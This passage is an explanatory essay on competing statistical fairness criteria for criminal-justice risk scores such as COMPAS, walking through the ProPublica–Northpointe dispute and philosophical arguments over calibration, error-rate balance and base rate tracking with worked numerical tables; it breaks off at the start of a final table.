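# Fairness Metrics and Political Disagreement over Criminal Justice Risk Tools

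## Risk scores in criminal justice and the dispute over COMPAS

A risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a person is to reoffend, be arrested again or miss a court date within a set period. Courts, prisons, parole boards and probation services in the United States use these scores to help decide whom to hold before trial, whom to release early and how closely to watch people in the community. Judges and parole officers have long had to guess who is dangerous. The legal scholar Mayson describes the recent change as a move from subjective judgement towards actuarial measurement, in which a formula built on past cases estimates risk from facts about a person.

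The best-known of these tools is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, derives the scores from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. According to *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica article that began the dispute over the tool, the formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, and the company treats the exact calculation as a trade secret. According to the article's technical companion, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, each person scored before trial in Broward County, Florida, gets at least three scores, for the risk of any reoffending, of violence and of failure to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10 and is labeled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The scores are deciles that rank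 the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

Agencies use these scores at many stages. In 2017 the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* collected answers from 43 states about six of them: release or detention before trial, programmes in jail, programmes in prison, discretionary release, supervision after prison, and probation. The scan did not cover sentencing, but by 2016 judges in at least nine states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, were receiving scores at sentencing. The effect of a high score depends on where it is used. At a bail hearing it can lead to detention, while in the federal probation system a high score on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment can bring extra help meant to lower the person's risk.

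### Predictions, outcomes and the rates that compare them

To check a score against what later happened, an analyst usually turns it into a yes-or-no prediction by choosing a threshold, the score above which a person counts as high risk. Suppose a county scores 100 people, waits two years and finds this:

| | Classed as low risk | Classed as high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 40 | 20 | 60 |
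| Reoffended | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out four quantities relevant to the dispute. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 are classed as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 50 as low risk, of whom 10 reoffend. The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffends, which is 40 of 100, or 40 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but were classed as high risk, which is 20 of 60, or 33 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people who reoffend but were classed as low risk, which is 10 of 40, or 25 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of people classed as high risk who reoffend, which is 30 of 50, or 60 percent.

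Let S be the score, t the threshold, and Y equal 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not. The false positive rate is P(S > t | Y = 0), the false negative rate is P(S ≤ t | Y = 1), and the positive predictive value is P(Y = 1 | S > t). The vertical bar means "among people for whom", and nearly everything in the COMPAS dispute depends on what is to the right of it. The 20 people in the top right of the invented table are 33 percent of those who did not reoffend and 40 percent of those classed as high risk. Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators and are easy to confuse.

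If the county raises the threshold, some people are classified as low risk instead of high risk, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, and opinions on that differ widely. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive.

### What ProPublica found in Broward County

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned that risk scores might be introducing bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. When the commission did not, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, did its own study. It chose Broward County, Florida, because the county is large and used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because the state has strong open-records laws. Through a records request, its reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610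 people and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth (a random check of 400 cases found about 4 percent were wrong matches) and looked for new arrests within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. The records showed new arrests, which are not the same as new crimes.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opened with two people booked for petty theft. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for another theft. Two cases prove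 very little about a formula, and the article's argument depends mainly on the counts it reports.

To count errors, ProPublica needed a threshold, so it classed medium and high scores, meaning those above 4, as "higher risk". It justified this by citing Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The error analysis covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

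| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have had a low score. Angwin and colleagues called this bias. They also ran a regression, a statistical method for holding other factors constant, and reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the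 same later outcome.

### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* still rejects the finding of racial bias. The company's main argument relied on the last row of the table. Roughly six in ten of the people COMPAS flagged had a new arrest, whether they were Black or white, so a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. Northpointe attributed the gap in error rates to applying an unbiased rule to two groups whose scores are distributed differently. It also said that ProPublica's error figures were of no practical use to people working in the system. A judge at a bail hearing knows the score but not the outcome, and an error rate calculated among people who will not reoffend describes a group that nobody in the courtroom can identify.

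A second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers unconnected with the company. They argued that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole, and that it had merged three risk bands into two. They also said it treated a difference in average scores as bias in itself, ignored the standards that psychologists and educators use to test for bias, and read meaning into a result (p = 0.0578) that misses the conventional cut-off for statistical significance even in a sample of over 10,000.

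They then tested, as those standards require, whether defendants with the same score were rearrested at the same rate in each group. Among 5,278 Black and white defendants, the rates were roughly equal. In the low band, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 56 and 53 percent in the medium band and 75 and 73 percent in the high band. Adding race to a model that already included the score barely improved its predictions. The rates were less closely matched for violent offences, with 47 percent of Black and 38 percent of white defendants in the high band rearrested, though the difference by race was again not statistically significant once the model included the score.

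Among the five complaints, the one about statistical significance is fair. The one about pretrial defendants is a better argument against Broward County than against ProPublica, since the county was using the scores that way, a practice Flores and colleagues chose not to discuss. The complaint about the bands fails on Flores and colleagues' own figures. At ProPublica's threshold, they found false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, close to the original result. When they counted only the high band as high risk, the rates dropped to 14 and 5 percent. Fewer people of either race were wrongly classified as high risk, but the ratio between the groups rose from about two to nearly three. ProPublica made the same point in its technical answer to Northpointe.

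In its general response to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that Black defendants in the data had more new arrests and that one would expect more of them to score high. But it argued that Northpointe was viewing the test from the perspective of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looks different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told the reporters that a score could be unbiased from the sentencing judge's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

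The same answer also confuses the two questions. ProPublica wrote that 45 percent of Black defendants classed as higher risk were misclassified, against 23 percent of white defendants. Those figures are false positive rates, the share of defendants with no new arrest who were classed as higher risk (805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants). Among defendants classed as higher risk, 805 of 2,174 Black defendants (37 percent) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41 percent) had no new arrest, so the gap is small and runs in the opposite direction. Northpointe and ProPublica both calculated correctly, but Northpointe divided the 805 by all Black defendants classed as higher risk, while ProPublica's tables divided them by all Black defendants with no new arrest.

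ProPublica's data contained a mistake that neither side noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had correctly dropped people who were scored too late for a full two-year follow-up and had no new arrest, but had kept the 998 late-scored people who did have one. This inflated the overall base rate of rearrest from 36 to 45 percent. With those people removed, the base rates fall to 43 percent for Black and 30 percent for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds. So does Northpointe's finding that the predictive values are roughly equal, though the gap between them is slightly wider.

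### Accuracy and present use

A common measure of a risk score's accuracy is how often a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Chance alone would give 50 percent. Flores and colleagues found 71 percent for COMPAS, with almost no difference by race, while ProPublica found 64 percent using a method that allows for varying follow-up times. By Barenstein's corrected counts, COMPAS correctly classified 66 percent of people at ProPublica's threshold, and predicting that nobody would have a new arrest would have been correct for 64 percent. That comparison is somewhat unfair to COMPAS, which does separate people who are often rearrested from people who seldom are. Flores and colleagues also cite decades of studies in which formulas predicted better than unaided professional judgement. Still, accuracy across a group is weak evidence about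 any one person's rating. Castillo (2026), summarising new work on prisoners' risk of reoffending, reports that models with similar accuracy can rate the same inmate differently.

Risk assessment tools are widely used despite their modest accuracy. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *Where are Risk Assessments Being Used*, whose data date from about 2019, found pretrial tools in most states. Eleven entire states and 178 counties elsewhere used one of a few common national tools. RAND's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) lists risk assessment among the criminal justice activities that AI now supports. California's prison system has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Michigan planned to start testing a new system for classifying prisoners on December 1, 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately but have not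 explained how they arrived at that figure, according to Cartwright's *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026). More broadly, the 2017 national survey found that 58 percent of the tools states had bought had never been validated on the local population.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that by the end of 2016 four groups of researchers had shown that when base rates differ, no score of realistic accuracy can give both sides what they wanted. Broward County officials told the reporters they were using COMPAS exactly as before. Corbett-Davies (2016), writing with colleagues in the *Washington Post*, thought that beneath the technical argument was an ethical question about what it means for an algorithm to be fair. The dispute may also be about the system that acts on the score. A judge wants to know how far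 to trust a high-risk score, while a defendant who would never have reoffended wants to know the chance of being locked up anyway. It is hard to say whose question should come first without some idea of what bail, punishment and parole are for.

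## Calibration: the same score means the same risk

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Flores and colleagues tested COMPAS for this property. Chouldechova writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w) for every score s, where Y = 1 means that the person reoffends, S is the person's score, and R is the person's group (b for Black, w for white). The rates are very close at some COMPAS scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of 7 were arrested again.

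A stricter form, which philosophers and computer scientists usually call calibration within groups, also requires the reoffending rate to equal the score. In every group, 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 must reoffend. COMPAS scores cannot meet this requirement as they stand because they are ranks, not probabilities. Some arguments for calibration support only the weaker form.

Predictive parity, the criterion Northpointe relied on, concerns the high-risk label. It requires P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = b) to equal P(Y = 1 | S > t, R = w) at a given threshold t. It looks like calibration under another name, but a calibrated score can fail it. Suppose a county uses a score with three values, 20, 50 and 80 percent, all of them accurate for both of its groups. It classes everyone above 40 percent as high risk, which gives 100 high-risk people in each group:

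| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 50 percent | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffended | 40 | 10 |
| People with a score of 80 percent | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, reoffended | 16 | 64 |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 74% |

The "high risk" label pools people at 50 percent with people at 80 percent, and the mix differs between the groups. If the county moved its threshold to 60 percent, only the people at 80 percent would count as high risk, and the two groups' predictive values would be equal again. In Chouldechova's analysis, COMPAS roughly satisfies both calibration and predictive parity if the threshold is 4 or higher. Pooling may also explain part of the racial gap that Flores and colleagues found in the low band. That band covers four scores, and Black defendants may be more common at the top of it.

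### The case for calibration

The argument for calibration has three premises. First, a risk score is evidence. A judge who reads an 8 wants to know what to believe about the defendant, and Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) connects equal predictive accuracy with that question. Second, the same evidence should not support different beliefs about people from different groups. Suppose an 8 meant an 80 percent risk for white defendants and a 60 percent risk for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would detain Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants, and a judge who knew about the gap could correct for it only by looking at each defendant's race. Third, holding people to different standards because of their group is unfair. If all three premises are true, a fair score has to be calibrated.

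Hedden (2021) gives a version of this argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness in *Fairness in machine learning*, and also holds that a fair procedure needs calibration once its thresholds are appropriate.

Miscalibrated risk scores for women show why the argument for calibration appeals to people. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that, when a man and a woman have similar criminal records, the woman is usually less likely to go on to commit a violent crime. A formula that leaves out sex therefore overstates women's risk and can encourage judges to treat them too harshly. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men.

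With that remedy, the score means the same for both sexes only because the formula treats them differently at an earlier step. Hedden considers an extreme case in which everyone in one room has a 10 percent chance of some outcome, everyone in another has a 30 percent chance, and the forecaster knows nothing else about them. The only calibrated forecast gives each person the rate for their room. If fairness required both calibration and blindness to group membership, no fair forecast would exist, and Hedden is inclined to drop the blindness requirement. Using race would be much more controversial than using sex, but it may not be necessary in Broward County, where Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues built their own model for violent reoffending and found that adding race did not improve its predictions.

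Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that miscalibration is unfair. He argues that people do not think it entails unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Few people would call an interview unfair because 70 percent of the applicants who do very well in it turn out to be good employees if they come from large firms, and 60 percent if they come from small ones. The example is persuasive partly because the size of a former employer is a less sensitive trait than race, and missing a job offer is less serious than going to jail. The complaint would be stronger if the gap were between Black and white applicants and the employer knew about it. So the third premise is plausible for some groups and some decisions, but we cannot tell which ones from the statistical condition alone.

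### Hedden's coins

Hedden's thought experiment is meant to show that calibration's rivals are less well supported than calibration. Each person in a population receives a coin at random and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A forecaster uses the number on each label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could expect to predict better, and the forecaster ignores the rooms.

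Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. For simplicity, Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads. In room B, 6 people in the first set and 4 in the second get heads. The base rate is therefore 10 out of 20 in both rooms, yet the forecaster's results look like this:

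| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
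| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row lists a fairness criterion from the literature, and the forecaster violates all ten. It satisfies only one of the eleven criteria Hedden examines, calibration within groups.

The failures come from how the coins are spread around the threshold. Most people in room A are fairly clear cases, while everyone in room B is close to even odds and so harder to predict. The forecaster applies the same rule to both rooms but makes twice as many mistakes in room B. Economists call this infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same for both.

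Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness, because each can fail in a case that is perfectly fair. Base rates are equal in his example, although most of the debate had blamed unequal base rates for the conflict between criteria. He allows that a violation may still be some evidence of unfairness. It may suggest, for instance, that an algorithm is relying on group membership. Predictive parity is one of the ten, so if the argument works, it rules out both Northpointe's main defence of COMPAS and ProPublica's main charge against it, but not the test that Flores and colleagues ran.

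Calibration was bound to survive in this set-up because the forecaster's scores are the true chances, so the positive case for it still rests on the argument about evidence. Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. He adds in a footnote that fairness may support only the weaker form, and that the match between rate and stated risk may be a matter of accuracy instead.

### A calibrated score can leave out what matters

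Corbett-Davies and Goel use redlining, the illegal practice of denying people loans because of the neighbourhood they live in, to show how little calibration guarantees. They imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. Within each postal area, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in areas where defaults are common. The bank bases its scores only on postal area, ignoring income and credit history. The scores are calibrated because applicants with the same score default at similar rates whatever their race. The bank can therefore cite them to justify refusing nearly every Black applicant, including people who would have repaid.

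The same thing could happen in a court. Suppose that among 100 defendants from one district, 50 have a 10 percent risk of reoffending and 50 have a 70 percent risk, and their criminal records clearly show which group each belongs to. A score based only on the district gives all of them 40 percent. This is accurate on average, since 40 of the 100 reoffend, and if Black and white residents of the district reoffend at the same rate, the score is calibrated by race. A court that detains everyone above 30 percent will hold all 100, but if the score also used criminal records, the court would release the 50 low-risk defendants. If most of the county's Black defendants live in that district, these extra detentions fall mostly on them.

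No ill will is needed. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that an inexperienced designer can do the same damage by overlooking an important predictor.

The example is consistent with Hedden's view that calibration may be necessary but is probably not sufficient. It does undermine the use of calibration as proof that a tool is fair. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues argue that scores and outcomes alone cannot show whether someone designed the scores to produce racial disparities. An outsider would need to see what went into the scores, and Equivant keeps its exact calculation secret.

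Their own model, which used every feature in their Broward County data except race, ranked a violent reoffender above a non-reoffender 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the COMPAS violence score. The small gap is indirect evidence that COMPAS probably used most of the useful information in those records. But the records held little beyond age, sex and prior convictions, and COMPAS could have lost more information for one group than the overall figures show.

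### One score, many groups

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the premise that calibration fixes what a score means. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a score may be calibrated for some of them and not for others. Hu gives an example with eight equally large groups of people, all of whom have a score of 8. The figures are the share with the predicted outcome:

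| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% |

The average is 80 percent for both Black and white people and for each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age, but it is badly miscalibrated by sex. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. A judge would estimate her risk at 80 percent by thinking of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5 percent by thinking of her as a woman, and 70 percent by considering all three facts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability seems to depend on which group they are compared with, and the statistics don't determine which group is right.

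Chouldechova reports that in initial studies, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, the federal probation tool, appeared to be calibrated by race but not by sex.

Designers can check calibration for more groups, including combinations such as young Black women, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Any imperfect score is wrong about some people, and one can always define a group made up of those people. Hu adds that if a court knew the right comparison group for each defendant, it could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration to interpret a score.

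One reply is that calibration is only a claim about averages, namely that a randomly chosen Black defendant and a randomly chosen white defendant with the same score have the same expected risk. Hu accepts this but thinks it offers little to actual defendants, who are not average members of any group. Another reply draws on Hedden's concern with unfairness to individuals because of their group. Hu answers that a formula combines many features, and a gap between groups does not show that someone's score is wrong because they belong to one particular group.

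Hu's argument shows that a calibrated 8 need not mean the same thing for everyone who gets it. It is a weaker objection to treating miscalibration as a warning. In Hu's table, a check by sex reveals a gap of 25 points, and a court that ignored it would be holding women whose average risk was much lower than that of the men it held. We can see that as a problem without settling Emily's true probability. Hu allows this use of calibration, as a diagnostic that prompts a search for other kinds of unfairness. Someone still has to decide which groups to check, and the reasons for choosing race or sex over, say, month of birth come from history and politics.

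### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva would replace calibration with a condition on averages, which he first proposed in 2022 and restates in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024). The difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between their base rates. If 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another reoffend, their average scores should be 10 points apart. The idea is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference in the groups themselves.

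Eva's case against calibration, which Hu reproduces, concerns car insurance. An algorithm scores drivers by their credit rating alone, and the four groups are the same size:

| | Actual risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Among drivers who score 5 percent, the young have a higher actual risk than the old. Among those who score 10 percent, the young have a lower risk, so the scores are not calibrated by age. These differences offset each other, and both age groups have an average risk of 3.75 percent. Their average score is also the same, 7.5 percent. Eva judges the algorithm fair to both groups and concludes that fairness does not require calibration.

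How much calibration and base rate tracking differ depends on the form of calibration. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that the strict form implies base rate tracking. If 70 percent of the people in a group with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and so on for every score, then the group's average score equals its base rate. The difference between two groups' average scores therefore equals the difference between their base rates. But scores can track base rates without being strictly calibrated. In one of the paper's examples, two of three people in one group reoffend and all three have a score of 5/6, while one of three in the other group reoffends and all three have a score of 1/2. Both averages are 1/6 above the base rate, so the differences still match. The same scores fail if base rate tracking compares ratios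 instead of differences, an alternative that Eva also considers.

The weaker form of calibration does not imply base rate tracking, so Eva's criterion is useful here. Suppose that, in both groups, 50 percent of people with a score of 0.9 reoffend and 40 percent of people with a score of 0.1 do. The scores are calibrated in the weak sense. If four-fifths of one group have the high score and four-fifths of the other have the low one, the average scores differ by 48 percentage points, while the base rates, 48 and 42 percent, differ by only 6. The scores fail base rate tracking because they exaggerate the difference between the groups. Applying the criterion to COMPAS would first require deciding what probability each rank from 1 to 10 stands for.

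Hu finds it hard to agree with Eva's verdict on the drivers. Credit ratings don't predict risk among the young drivers in the table, yet the algorithm assigns some of them twice the risk of others. An old driver with good credit, whose risk is overrated compared with a young driver's, gets little comfort from learning that the risk of old drivers with bad credit is underrated. The criterion also compares groups by their base rates, so it inherits the reference class problem. It doesn't help with redlining either, because strictly calibrated scores satisfy it, including the 40 percent for everyone in the district.

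The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises a different objection. Eva thinks it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier, but airports screen everyone's bags even though passengers pose different risks, and people regard that as fair. This objection seems weaker than Hu's because Eva's criterion is about predictions, and airport staff screen everyone without predicting that everyone is equally dangerous. Eva's own example is closer to the courts. If women reoffended much less often than men, it would be plainly unfair to predict that they reoffend at a similar rate.

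### From rooms to racial groups

Hedden's coin example also satisfies Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. The example therefore cannot be used to choose between base rate tracking and calibration. More fundamentally, critics question whether a case about coins can show much about race.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that the label on a coin is a fact about that coin, while a defendant's risk score is based on what other people with similar records went on to do. A defendant can therefore object to being judged by other people's conduct, an objection that no one in Hedden's rooms has.

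Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, is partly a social creation and a basis of historical oppression, and that it affects how people behave and what their records contain. He also expects that real groups with equal base rates would usually have more similar spreads of risk than his two rooms. But he holds that one fair case that violates a criterion, however unrealistic, shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. In another version, without coins, people with perfectly calibrated predictions of reoffending are sorted at random into two rooms, whatever injustice lies behind their records. The predictions can violate the ten criteria between the rooms and still not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

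This reply works against someone who claims that error rates must be equal between any two groups, but few people want to claim that. A supporter of equal error rates can say that the criterion applies only to races and other groups with a history of mistreatment, in which case random rooms are not a counterexample. Hu makes the related methodological point that when the people in an example have only one feature, the problem of choosing among their groups cannot come up. The writers also mean different things by fairness. By Hu's account, Eva means fairness to groups, Hedden means not treating individuals unfairly because of their group, and Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, mean non-discrimination. An example that settles the question for one kind of fairness may not settle it for the others.

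Hedden's best answer is that if history makes unequal error rates wrong, the injustice lies in society or in how courts use the score, and the prediction may be the wrong place to repair it. He draws an analogy with a city that charges drivers at rush hour to reduce traffic. The charge takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes, but the city would do better to keep it and cut taxes for low earners than to complicate the charge. With risk scores, the equivalent might be reparations, criminal justice reform or a change in what courts do with a high score. Hedden accepts that such repairs may be politically impossible, and that in that case there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself.

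## Equal error rates: how mistakes fall on each group

A score has equal error rates at a given threshold if every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In the notation used for calibration, P(S > t | Y = 0, R = b) must equal P(S > t | Y = 0, R = w), and P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, R = b) must equal P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, R = w). Computer scientists often call this condition equalized odds, and Chouldechova calls it error rate balance. She found that COMPAS fails both parts across the range of possible thresholds.

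An "error" here is a mistaken decision about a person, which can happen even when the risk score is accurate. If a score of 60 percent is accurate, 40 of every 100 people who receive it will not reoffend. A court that detains all 100 makes 40 errors, because it could safely have released those 40 people.

ProPublica mixed up the denominators, and so does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait. The correct denominator is the people who do not have the trait. Long suspects that equal false positive rates are appealing partly because they sound like calibration.

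In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman proposes a looser condition, error ratio parity, which requires only that the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate be the same in each group. Suppose a tool has false positive and false negative rates of 20 and 10 percent in one group, and 40 and 20 percent in another. The ratio is 2 in both groups, so the tool meets the condition, although both kinds of mistake are twice as common in the second group. COMPAS does not meet the condition, because at ProPublica's threshold the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

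### The complaint of someone who would not reoffend

Some defendants would commit no further crime if released, but a court cannot tell who they are, so it will detain some of them needlessly. Supporters of equal error rates argue that these defendants are alike in the way that matters, because detaining them would prevent no crime, and so should face the same risk of needless detention whatever their race. Among Broward County defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score.

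Chouldechova works out what the gap costs them. Suppose a court gives a long penalty, t_max, to everyone classed as high risk and a short one, t_min, to everyone else. (Her preprint prints this rule the wrong way round, but her proof uses the version given here.) Among people in group r who do not reoffend, a share equal to FPR_r, the group's false positive rate, get the long penalty and the rest get the short one. Their average penalty is

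t_min + (t_max − t_min) × FPR_r.

Subtracting the white average from the Black average leaves

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR_b − FPR_w).

Among people who do not reoffend, the gap in expected penalty is the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the penalties. Among people who do reoffend, it is (t_max − t_min) × (FNR_w − FNR_b), where FNR is the false negative rate. If high risk meant 30 days in jail and low risk meant immediate release, then at ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants with no new arrest. Among defendants with a new arrest, the difference would be 5.9 days.

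Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical sentencing rules, modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines, to the Broward data. One used a single threshold, and the other raised the sentence step by step with the score. Under both, Black defendants got longer average sentences than white defendants facing equally serious charges, both among those who were rearrested and among those who were not. The exception was the most serious grade of charge, which had few cases. The gap therefore remains even without a single threshold. The formula assumes that a high score leads to harsher treatment, and the complaint would lose its force if a high score led to help instead.

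### Long's graded papers

Long argues that the complaint is not about fairness at all. In his view a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone who might suffer from a mistake, and the threshold reflects that weight. In a simple model, a court puts a value on each of four results: needless detention (FP), release of someone who reoffends (FN), detention of someone who would have reoffended (TP) and release of someone who does not (TN). Detention is the better choice when a person's risk is above

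(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN).

If a correct decision is worth 0, a needless detention −1 and a release followed by a new crime −2, the court should detain people whose risk is above one third. This threshold depends on how bad each outcome is, not on base rates or false positive rates. If each kind of mistake is equally bad for everyone, the threshold should be the same for everyone. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, as Long sees many reasons to believe, a higher threshold for Black defendants might be justified.

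To show that the false positive rate measures something else, Long imagines a teacher grading papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and in each section 80 percent of the Bs the teacher gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
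| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |
| Share of As that are right | 90% | 60% |

In Long's example, Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He protests that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in his section as in Section 1. Long thinks Filbert is clearly mistaken, because the teacher graded both sections the same way and he therefore has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Long argues more generally that a higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer to have belonged to another group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint of unfairness based on that rate, and if nobody has a complaint, the gap is not unfair.

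Equal false positive rates are not enough for fairness either. Suppose the teacher marks Section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly. Its false positive rate rises to 15 percent, still far below Section 2's, yet Section 1's students are now the ones with a grievance. Marking Section 1 down further, until 8 of its 20 A papers got Bs, would equalize the rates but make the grading worse.

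The example is less clear than it looks. Long puts Filbert's risk of error at 20 percent in either section, but that is the chance that a B is wrong. Filbert is complaining about the chance that an A paper gets a B, which is 10 percent in one section and 40 percent in the other. The last row of the table, which follows from Long's numbers, shows that As are also much less reliable in Section 2. If the teacher used one method throughout, the A papers in Section 2 must have been harder to tell from B papers. Filbert's own paper would have got a B in either section, so he has no reason to switch. Long's first step therefore holds when changing a person's group would leave the evidence about that person unchanged, which is much less obvious in the case of race.

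Long also explains why the complaint is so appealing. He imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. If the organisers know that 150 people are short enough but have room for only 120, the fair solution is a lottery that gives each of the 150 the same 20 percent chance of missing out. Equal false positive rates look like such a lottery among people who would not reoffend. But unlike the organisers, who know who is short enough, a court does not know who would reoffend, so it has to weigh the risk of both mistakes for each defendant.

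### The same risks in different proportions

Hedden's coins illustrated infra-marginality, the dependence of error rates on how risk is spread within a group, for two groups with equal base rates. With unequal base rates it produces gaps much like those in Broward County. Suppose a county's scores take only two values, 20 and 60 percent, both accurate, and the court detains everyone above 50 percent:

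| | Group A | Group B |
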